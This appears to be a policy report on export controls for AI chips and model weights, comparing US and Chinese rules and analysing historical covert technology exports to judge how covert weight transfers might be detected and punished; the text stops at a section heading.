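The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mainly restricting foreign data centres that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips over the internet. Chinese developers could not freely import the best chips, but they could rent them in countries such as Malaysia. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI, describes the aim as bringing remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments.

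Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

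The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American developer can therefore still build up computing power in Singapore. The exporter's reports will give the government some record of the chips but do not have to list which models the developer puts on them.

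Morrison Foerster gives the limit for "large amounts" as 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800 and its newer B200 about 36,000:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s.
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 B200s.

The small installation described earlier, with 16 accelerators running a copied 2-terabyte model, would score about 576,000 if it used B200s, which is less than 5 per cent of the limit. The rule could stop a Chinese company from training a successor on rented chips or serving millions of customers, but it would not stop a small group from running a stolen or secretly purchased model on a couple of rented servers.

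The regulation requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, and it adds up computing power across linked sites. An investigator who already suspected a covert transfer could ask a data centre for those ownership records, which could be useful evidence. But the regulation does not control the export of weights, and it does not adopt the June letter's theory that using a model remotely is itself an export.

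### The weakness of a compute threshold

If Congress or BIS wanted to restore a standing control on weights, the old threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be an unreliable guide. BIS had observed that leading developers were increasing their computing power severalfold each year, and the rule assumed that the most capable models could be identified by the size of their training runs.

Better training methods could let a company train a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Classification 4E091 would not have covered that model, however capable it was.

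The problem would grow with time. If developers need *g* times less computing power each year to reach a given ability, a model that required 10²⁶ operations at the start requires

10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. With *g* = 3, chosen only as an illustration, the figure falls to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. A company could then train a model as capable as the ones that worried BIS in January 2025 with a ninth of the threshold. BIS had allowed for changes to the number, but it would have had to lower it constantly, and each reduction would bring in more small companies and universities.

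Outsiders would also have trouble checking how much computation a developer used to train a model. BIS would largely depend on the developer's own records, and a dishonest company could claim to be just below the threshold. What to count is also debatable. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, and the second model's total then looks low if it leaves out the first model's computation.

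Training compute has advantages as a legal test. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can apply for a licence in time. It also cannot lower the figure by making the model perform badly on purpose, as it might with a test of the model's abilities.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control based on them in a temporary category for new technologies. A test of hacking ability would measure what officials fear more directly than a count of computing operations. But someone would have to run the test, and the government might not know that an unreleased model existed. The June letter avoided both problems by naming two models, but only because Anthropic had already announced them.

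### Whether weights are protected speech

Any control on weights may face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The argument dates from the 1990s, when the government used export rules to stop people from posting encryption programs online, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger sued. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, an appeals court sided with Junger in 2000, reasoning that source code can be speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

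Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. A programmer can read source code to learn how it works, but people don't read a model's weights to learn what their author thinks, so the reasoning that protected Junger's code does not easily apply to them. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are nonetheless models of expressive activity, because they are made from human writing and produce more of it. It concludes that courts should treat them as something close to pure speech and demand a very strong reason for any restriction, though it accepts that lawmakers can still regulate AI systems.

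Even if weights are speech, the government can restrict some uses of them. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program for unlocking DVDs, although it agreed that the program was partly expressive. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally. An export control on a model that can break into computer networks could rest on the same distinction. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a Californian safety bill, calls the objection that limits on sharing weights censor speech "quite weak". Its authors disagree about whether the bill was good policy, which makes their agreement on the constitutional point more persuasive.

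*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. When the government licenses speech, courts have traditionally required a prompt decision, quick judicial review and limits on official discretion. The June letter provided none of these safeguards. It arrived without a detailed explanation, and the models became available again after Anthropic negotiated with the department that had restricted them.

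The free-speech argument is strongest for a developer that wants to publish its weights and weakest for one that wants to sell them in secret. A hidden sale to a single foreign government adds nothing to public debate and depends on the public not finding out. If a badly drafted control covers both, a court might strike down the whole rule in a case about an open-weight developer, and prosecutors would lose the part they needed against covert sellers.

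### Enforcement without a border check

With a clear rule, US law could forbid most covert transfers of model weights and make them punishable by long prison sentences, though prosecutors would have to prove the case. The law provides no comparable means of detecting a transfer. Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, but weights sent over a network pass through no checkpoint where anyone asks for a licence. The government mostly learns from licence applications what honest exporters intend to do, because someone transferring weights covertly would not apply.

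According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Commerce Department is solely responsible for investigating violations of the export regulations. Miller & Chevalier reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 financial year and has asked for another $215 million for 2027. The $215 million would more than double its enforcement team and pay for specialised engineers. More agents can follow up more leads, but those leads must still come from someone inside or close to the company unless the government gains the power to inspect developers routinely.

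A clear, published export control would make such leads more likely. At present, the law in most cases does not require a licence to copy a closed model to a foreign data centre, so an engineer making the copy has no licence to ask about. If the law did require one, the engineer, the cloud provider and the company's lawyers could ask to see it before the copy went out. An executive would then have to forge the licence or explain to each of them why it was missing.

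## China's controls and the order to reverse the sale of Manus

American export law can punish a secret transfer, but prosecutors must first learn of it and show that it needed a licence. China's government can put more direct pressure on a company and its founders. In April 2026 it ordered Meta and the start-up Manus to reverse a sale they had completed four months earlier. Since October it has also required Chinese companies to register exports of certain AI technologies in advance.

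### How Manus left China and what followed

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), the company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it rebranded as a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the company in December. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) puts the price at around $2 billion.

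| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Manus becomes a Singapore company |
| 29 December 2025 | Meta acquires Manus |
| 8 January 2026 | China's commerce ministry says it will review the deal |
| March 2026 | Chinese authorities bar the founders from leaving the country |
| 27 April 2026 | The government orders the two companies to reverse the sale |
| 11 August 2026 | Manus tells users that it will become independent again |
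| Early September 2026 | Manus resumes independent operations |

In January the ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. But the April order followed a foreign investment review, so it did not settle whether Manus had broken export rules by moving its technology to Singapore. According to an AI-generated summary beside Caixin's article, the Chinese lawyer Zhan Kai thought that moving the code could have brought Manus under export rules even though it had no foundation model of its own. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Meta as saying the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

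Separating the companies took months. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind it down, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy it back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, Manus announced that it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since the day of the sale. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirms that the original founders are running the company again.

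It is less clear who owns Manus. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about making the Chinese technology company Tencent its largest shareholder. If that happens, Beijing may have more influence over Manus than it did before Meta's offer.

### What the government used as leverage

Registering the company in Singapore did not protect its founders. Once the authorities barred them from leaving China, they could not work at Meta's offices or run the business from Singapore, and resisting the review became much riskier for them. The travel ban also hurt Meta, which had presumably paid partly for the founders' skills. Redwood Research's essay on American developers cited no comparable power to keep employees in the United States.

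After Manus moved its headquarters abroad and laid off staff in China, it had fewer assets there that the government could seize. But its technology came from early work its engineers had done in China, which gave the commerce ministry a reason to examine the sale even though the company was by then legally foreign.

Meta and Manus's founders also had future business to protect. Chinese companies buy a lot of advertising on Meta's apps to reach foreign customers, although the government blocks the apps in China. The founders would want investors and partners for whatever they did next, and Chinese ones would hesitate to back people in open conflict with the state. It is unclear how much either concern mattered, but Meta gave up a $2 billion purchase while maintaining that it had broken no law.

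China could not have forced Meta's managers in California to obey. The order worked because the buyer and the founders both had something to lose in China, which might not be true of another buyer. For example, a foreign intelligence service that had secretly bought a model would have no advertising revenue at risk and would be very unlikely to return the files at a Chinese ministry's request.

### What the order could not easily undo

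A company can return shares, end contracts and separate its computer systems, and outsiders can see most of this happening, but knowledge is harder to return. Manus announced the separation 225 days after the sale, which gave Meta's engineers time to read Manus's code and learn how its agent worked. Reports of the separation cover users' data, staff and ownership, but they do not establish whether Meta returned or deleted any Manus technology it had already built into its own products.

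Even a promise of deletion would be hard to check. Someone would have to search Meta's servers and backups for copies, and engineers who understood a useful method could recreate it from memory. Manus's deletion of user data does not solve this problem, because that data belonged to customers and had little to do with how the agent worked.

A file of model weights would have been harder still to recover. Suppose that Manus had owned a leading closed model and had given Meta a copy on the day of the sale:

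- 29 December to 27 April = 119 days before the government's order.
- Raschka's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones = 93 days.

Even if Meta had deleted its copy on the day of the order, it would have been able to use the model the whole time it was better than any model Meta could download for free.

The authorities also had an unusually easy start because Meta announced the purchase, and the ministry promised a review ten days later. A covert transfer would not be announced, so the authorities would not know when to begin a review or whom to stop from leaving the country. The case is strong evidence that an AI company with founders in China cannot simply move abroad and sell itself. It is much weaker evidence about whether a developer could covertly transfer frontier weights, because Manus's leaders acted in public and sold a company that makes AI agents, not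 frontier models.

### Announcement No. 48

In July the commerce ministry consulted AI companies about how to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's technology and best-known start-ups. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, citing two people involved, reports that officials discussed limiting foreign downloads of model weights. They also discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story. The rules officials proposed in October are milder than either idea.

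On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry issued Announcement No. 48. It includes a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. It also requires exporters to register those technologies, starting immediately and continuing until the final catalogue takes effect. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted it by early December, so only the registration requirement is in force for now.

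The catalogue has covered civilian know-how since 2001, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). It is separate from the export controls on dual-use goods that Beijing has used to restrict critical minerals in its disputes with Washington. The previous revision, in July 2025, was about battery materials and traditional building techniques, according to the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*.

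The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, meaning exporters would need a licence. The ministry's spokesperson gave examples in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Exporting technology that uses AI to write and modify malicious code would be banned, while exporting technology that uses AI to help people find software vulnerabilities would require a licence. This distinction may be hard to apply, since a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities is often good at exploiting them too.

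Under the registration duty, a company must tell the ministry before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
- lets a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of technology in China.

The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the price. Exports under way on 16 October also count. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, who says the duty goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect investments and corporate deals.

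The third case looks designed for a sale like Manus's, although Manus was already a Singapore company by December 2025. The duty to register might have mattered more in the summer of 2025, when Manus moved its technology there. If the duty had applied then, and Manus had judged that its agent was on the list, officials would have learned of the move months before Meta became involved.

### Three tests for a large model

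The draft's thresholds for large models became widely known through Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, lists them from the account's post. A model would meet the threshold if it passed any one of these tests:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations;
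- it has more than 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The compute figure is the same one that the abandoned American rule used. Having three alternatives makes it harder for a capable model to escape, because each test can catch models that the others miss. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations *C* needed for training from the number of parameters *N* that the model uses for each token and the number of training tokens *D*:

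*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which keeps *N* low. Take an invented model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time and learns from 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴.

That is only 9 per cent of the compute threshold, but the model easily exceeds the parameter threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). *从1.6万亿到5万亿*, a personal column and so weaker evidence, gives 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which would put it below the parameter threshold.

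The ranking test could catch a smaller model that is exceptionally good. It also adjusts as the field advances, whereas officials would have to revise a compute threshold every few months. But the result depends on who does the ranking. If a list counts every version of every American model separately, there may be no Chinese model in the top ten. An unchanged model can also drop out of the top ten overnight when competitors release better ones.

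The ranking test has a larger weakness when a transfer is covert, because an unreleased model would not appear on a public list, and a developer that tested it privately could make it perform badly on purpose. Officials would then have to rely on the other two tests, but they could learn only the parameter count from the files themselves.

Other parts of the draft apply regardless of a model's size. Stan reports that it would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", which Chinese law treats as the most important to national security, and restrict exports of those trained on the less sensitive "important data". It would also ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. A company might not know whether officials would classify part of a huge training set as important, so the data rules could cover more models than the thresholds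 do.

### When putting a model abroad counts as an export

The ministry's spokesperson said the main criterion is whether restricted technology moves out of China. BIS traditionally applied a similar test to cloud software. The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model in each case.

| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | Not an export of the model |
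| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As weights that the developer is about to publish | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may apply |
| On servers abroad that somebody else controls | An export that needs an ordinary licence |

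With an automatic licence, a company can export almost as soon as it files the paperwork. The government would therefore let a developer publish a powerful model with little delay, but would look closely at a sale to a single foreign customer. This makes sense for a country whose open models have won many users abroad. Unlike a secret sale, publication also doesn't give one buyer an advantage over everybody else.

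The exemption for lightweight versions fits the main criterion less well, because the weights of a model that runs on a foreign user's device have left China. Officials presumably think such models are too weak to matter. The definition of "lightweight" is then very important, because developers can compress a large model into a much smaller file.

The draft also differs from the American letter of June 2026, which treated any foreigner's access to Anthropic's models as a transfer. China's approach focuses on copies of the weights, does not restrict online access, and interferes far less with ordinary business.

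### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of China's best-known AI developers, had completed their registrations and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions. Public knowledge of the registrations seems to come only from this post. The post was meant to reassure companies that they could keep doing business abroad, so the account had a reason to publicise two quick successes.

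*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models before the registrations, which therefore did not open foreign markets to the company. If the post is accurate, the registrations show that the ministry can handle a filing from a cooperative company within a week, but not how it would treat a company that registered late, described its model wrongly or did not register.

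The announcement requires companies to register before they export but does not mention waiting for approval. But if DeepSeek and MiniMax "obtained" rights, as the post puts it, officials may be treating registration as a form of permission. A company that expects a refusal would then have a stronger motive to decide that its technology is not on the list.

### Exporters who classify themselves

The spokesperson said that exporters should judge for themselves whether a technology falls under the registration duty, and can consult the ministries if they have trouble. This is practical because a developer knows how many parameters its model has and what data it was trained on, whereas officials would need months and a large technical staff to examine every model. The ministry also says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds, which should leave honest companies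 with fewer doubtful cases.

Self-classification does little to stop leaders who want to hide a transfer. They can report training compute just below 10²⁶ operations, describe the files as a lightweight model, or fail to register. The announcement itself names no penalty for failing to register and provides for no routine inspections that might uncover a false answer.

Registration may still help investigators after a covert transfer. If they find a Chinese model on a foreign company's servers, they can look for a filing that names that company. A missing filing would be a clear breach to pursue, and a false one would show that someone had lied. The developer's employees and lawyers can also ask to see the filing before a copy goes abroad.

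The duty is probably also more effective in China than it would be elsewhere, because the government doesn't rely on the catalogue alone. A founder considering leaving a sale unregistered knows what happened to the founders of Manus. But that deters only people who live in China, travel there or have family or property there, and only if they expect the authorities to find out.

The easiest way around the system may start with a legal export. A developer could register the export of a copy of the weights to its own data centre in Singapore and receive an automatic licence once the new catalogue is in force. If it later gave the weights to a foreign buyer in Singapore, no technology would cross the Chinese border in that transfer. The American rules on in-country transfers are written for this kind of handover. China's duty to register foreign licensing might cover the transfer to the buyer,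 and officials could attach conditions to the original export. Under the spokesperson's criterion alone, though, the developer could argue that the export had already taken place with the government's approval.

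## Past covert technology exports and how they were discovered

The closest precedents for a covert transfer of model weights come from other industries, where companies have hidden illegal exports from their governments for years. Detailed public records exist for three of these companies: Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that sells chip-design tools; Pratt & Whitney Canada, which makes aircraft engines; and Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker that was controlled by the electronics company Toshiba. Two men who took digital secrets from their employers are also useful for comparison. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, the hacking-tools division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, and Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google.

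| Case | What moved | Who knew | How long it lasted | What exposed it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip-design tools worth $45 million, to a Chinese military university | Sales staff in China and, from 2020, compliance staff | 2015 to early 2021 | A review by the company's compliance staff | More than $140 million |
| Pratt & Whitney Canada | Engine software for a Chinese attack helicopter | The company from 2000; its parent had questions by 2004 | 2002 to 2005 | A question from investors | More than $75 million |
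| Toshiba Machine | Eight machines for making submarine propellers, to the Soviet Union | The subsidiary's top managers | 1981 to 1984 | Intelligence reports and possibly an insider | A fine of about $15,700, two suspended sentences and trade bans |
| Williams | Eight components of hacking tools, to a Russian broker | Williams and the buyer | 2022 to 2025 | Not explained in the Justice Department's announcement | 87 months in prison and $1.3 million forfeited |
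| Ding | More than 1,000 files about Google's AI data centres, to his own account | Ding | May 2022 to December 2023, with a gap | Google's monitoring and news of his start-up | Just under a year in prison |

### Colleagues who knew and kept quiet

In February 2015 the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on its export blacklist. The university had used American chips in supercomputers that officials believed were simulating nuclear explosions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Cadence Design Systems, the company's export control officer told colleagues by email the same day that sales to the university would now require licences. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary went on supplying the university through a front company. By September 2020 it had made at least 56 illegal exports: 10 sales of hardware, 17 of software, 7 of chip-design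 technology and 22 loans of hardware. The department's press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, gives the total as 59.

Many employees could have reported the exports. Technicians installed the equipment on a campus they knew was a military site. One sales director gave colleagues a presentation about the embargo, and the export control officer trained the same sales staff to recognise military customers. Yet some of the sales staff hid the customer's identity from the compliance staff, and the plea agreement mentions no employee who warned the compliance staff.

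Money was only part of the reason staff stayed silent. In 2020, commissions that may have come from this customer made up almost half of one account manager's pay, but less than 1.5 per cent of the pay of three more senior sales employees. Until 2019, Cadence also had only one export control officer, so staff with doubts had few people to raise them with.

The case is discouraging for anyone who expects a witness to expose a covert transfer. It also suggests that each export carried little risk. If each of the 56 had independently had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that all of them would go unnoticed would have been only

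0.95⁵⁶ = 0.057,

or about 6 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance for each export, it would have been 57 per cent. One case cannot establish the true figure, but a low one fits the record better.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United Technologies Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges* describes how Pratt & Whitney Canada helped China develop the Z-10, its first modern attack helicopter. The company knew in 2000 that the helicopter was military and that supplying American components for it would be illegal. When the Chinese side said it would also build a civilian version, the company's marketing staff privately questioned whether that version was real. Doubts within the corporate group led one supplier to stop, but the exports continued.

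Hamilton Sundstrand, an American sister company of Pratt & Whitney Canada, wrote the software that controlled the engines. It believed the helicopter was civilian until early 2004, when it learned of a possible export problem and stopped work. The parent company, United Technologies, also began asking questions. Pratt & Whitney Canada then modified the software on its own and kept exporting it until June 2005. None of the three companies told the US government until July 2006.

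Toshiba Machine comes closest to a transfer ordered by a developer's leadership. A lawyer hired by the parent company found that the subsidiary's top management had knowingly authorised the sales, according to the Christian Science Monitor. His firm's report described burned records and stifled whistleblowers, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. So some employees apparently objected, but their managers had approved the sales. The parent company maintained that it knew nothing until police raided the subsidiary in May 1987.

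### What brought the transfers to light

In 2020 BIS tightened its rules on exports to military users, which led Cadence's compliance staff to review the company's Chinese customers and discover the illegal sales. They found no public record of the front company, but Cadence's own files listed contacts who had university email addresses and showed hardware installed on the campus. Cadence stopped selling to the front company that September. The files had contained such evidence for years, so an earlier review by someone independent of the sales team could probably have found it.

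After the discovery, Cadence did not immediately stop the transfers or report them. It agreed to assign the front company's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer with close links to the same university. Phytium promised not to use the tools for military products, and Cadence checked that Phytium was a separate legal entity. But some Cadence employees regarded Phytium and the front company as effectively the same customer. Cadence kept sending Phytium software and design technology until February 2021, the same month BIS demanded records from Cadence. The plea agreement does not explain what alerted BIS.

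An investor group forced the disclosure at United Technologies by asking in early 2006 whether Pratt & Whitney Canada's work on the Z-10 helicopter might break American law. The companies made their first disclosure about six months later and falsely claimed that they had not known of the helicopter's military purpose until 2003 or 2004. The investors could ask because they knew that the helicopter existed and who had worked on it. Outsiders might have no comparable knowledge of a secret copy of a model.

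There are two accounts of how the Toshiba sales were discovered, and King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) says both may be partly right. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the deal, tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine. He then reported the sale to COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and connected this with other evidence.

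The timing in the submarine account is uncertain because US authorities contradicted one another about whether the Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. A sudden improvement in a rival's technology can justify an investigation, but the rival may have made the improvement itself or obtained it elsewhere. The blackmail account is plausible because intermediaries in an illegal sale know enough to expose it and may feel little loyalty to the seller.

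At Google, the relevant records existed from the beginning, but nobody searched them for more than a year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the sequence:

- 21 May 2022: Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal account.
- 2 May 2023: He makes the last upload in this series, by which time he has taken more than 1,000 files.
- 2 December 2023: He uploads more files from China, and Google detects this.
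- 8 December 2023: He signs a statement that he has deleted all the confidential material in his possession.
- 29 December 2023: Google learns that he presented his own AI start-up to investors in Beijing in November. It searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads.

Google took 587 days to discover the first uploads. Its automatic monitoring caught the later incident, but Google learned the full extent only after news of the investor meeting gave it a reason to look further back. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

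In the four cases with a public account of the discovery, the decisive information came from company records, investors, intelligence or people close to the deal. Customs inspections exposed none of the four. Japan's trade ministry had approved the Toshiba exports because the company described the machines as a simpler model that it could legally sell.

The Williams case shows how a secret sale can work commercially, though it gives no evidence about detection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams signed several written contracts with the Russian broker, each providing for an initial payment in cryptocurrency and further payments for continuing support. The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker* dates the thefts to between 2022 and 2025. So the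 two sides did business for some time even though neither could take the other to court, perhaps because each expected further business from the other.

The prices were also low compared with the harm. Williams sold the tools for up to $4 million, while his employer lost $35 million. A manager who has access to a developer's weights but doesn't hold a fortune in its shares might accept a similar sum.

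### From suspicion to proof

A government that learns of a transfer may still need a long time to establish what happened. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, dates the first intelligence to early or mid-1986. The United States confronted Japan, which denied the allegation. In December a senior Pentagon official returned with better evidence, but Japan rejected it, using information from Toshiba. Japan began an investigation only in April 1987, after American press reports, and admitted the violations between May and July.

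Japan's government had relied on the suspect for its facts. COCOM could do little to check those facts because it was a voluntary arrangement with about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000 (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). King's College London reports that Norwegian investigators were reluctant to dig deeper because the state owned Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, the arms maker that supplied the machines' computer controls. A government that owns part of an AI developer, or depends on it for defence work, might be similarly reluctant to investigate it.

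The CIA article is a personal account by an officer who defended the agency's analysis, so it presents one side of a bitter argument in Washington. But it usefully distinguishes what an intelligence service knows from what a prosecutor can prove. In August 1987 the CIA told officials about evidence that Toshiba itself, not just its subsidiary, had sent microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe. The officer calls this evidence strong but not conclusive. Japan denied any wrongdoing, and some American officials remained unconvinced. A Pentagon official complained that the agency should report only what it could prove in court.

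Proving motive can be even harder. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August, reasoning that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", not an intent to give it secrets (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Prosecutors in a model-weights case might face the same problem if the developer had sold to a private company that later served a foreign state. An export charge would be simpler because it depends on whether the seller lacked a licence and knew the export was illegal.

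### Penalties and the delay before them

Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025, more than four years after BIS asked for its records. Its criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) imposed a further $95 million. After the agencies credited each other's penalties, Cadence owed more than $140 million, about three times the value of the exports. By the earlier calculation, a penalty of that size would deter only a seller who put the chance of discovery at roughly one third or more. The Cadence sales team operated for more than five years without interference and may well have thought the chance was lower.

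Pratt & Whitney Canada hoped that helping with the Z-10 would open up a Chinese civilian helicopter market worth up to $2 billion, much more than the illegal sale itself, and it privately called the work a "calculated risk". In 2012 the companies involved agreed to pay more than $75 million, just under 4 per cent of that $2 billion. A frontier developer might make a similar calculation about a host country that offered it cheap electricity or a large market. A fine based on the price of the weights would then leave out most of what the developer stood to gain.

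The Toshiba case shows how delay can weaken enforcement. By the time police arrested the suspects, Japan's three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, so the court could convict only over parts and software the company supplied later. It fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and suspended the prison sentences of two executives.

Other consequences were much more serious. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. According to the National Archives' *Executive Orders*, the United States barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, with some exceptions, and stopped federal agencies from buying from them or their parents. Toshiba Machine's parent denied any part in the sales but still lost two executives and much of its reputation.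 A large developer might therefore fear losing customers and government contracts more than a fine.

Williams must serve 87 months, while Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The judge considered Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

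### Why smuggled chips leave more evidence

AI chips are the nearest physical counterpart to model weights. In his April testimony, Lohn said that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of these chips despite American export controls. He cited a case in which the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert advanced AI technology. The scale of the smuggling shows that physical goods can also escape the authorities, which Lohn blames partly on a lack of money at BIS.

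Chip smugglers have to keep shipping, because a buyer who wants twice the computing power needs twice the chips. Every delivery requires a supplier, a carrier and a building with enough electricity, and investigators can compare sales records with the hardware they find. Lohn expects Congress to consider more bills on collecting location information from chips, but a file of weights has no hardware of its own that could report its location.

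Partial enforcement therefore works much better against chips. If the authorities stop 70 per cent of shipments, the buyer gets only 30 per cent of the computing power. With weights, the buyer needs just one complete copy. If the authorities stop each attempt with probability *b*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − *b*ⁿ.

If *b* is 70 per cent and there are three attempts, the buyer has a 66 per cent chance of getting the entire model. This assumes that a failed attempt does not alert the authorities, which is more realistic for three unconnected insiders than for one company under investigation, where catching the first attempt could prevent the rest.

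### The transfers that nobody found

All five cases became public because somebody discovered them, so they cannot show what share of covert transfers the authorities catch. If *N* similar transfers remain hidden, the detection rate is

5 ÷ (5 + *N*).

The share of covert transfers that were discovered is 100 per cent if *N*, the number that went undiscovered, is zero and 10 per cent if *N* is 45, and the public record would be the same either way. The known cases are also not a random sample of discovered transfers, because prosecutors prefer cases they can prove in open court, and an intelligence service that learns of a transfer may keep quiet to protect its source.

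When Norwegian police investigated Kongsberg's part in the Toshiba affair, they found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, along with Kongsberg controls (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*). If all those sales broke the rules, the eight Toshiba machines were only about 5 per cent of the total. The figure covers one industry in one decade, but it is rare evidence of how far a count of known cases can fall below the true number.

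The periods in the table are also probably shorter than those for covert transfers in general, because the table omits transfers that are still hidden. If 100 covert transfers had all begun five years ago, each with a 10 per cent chance of discovery in every year that it stayed hidden, the authorities would have found about 41 of them by now, on average in the third year. Someone who studied only those 41 would conclude that discovery usually takes about three years, although the average for all 100 would eventually be ten.

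### What carries over to model weights

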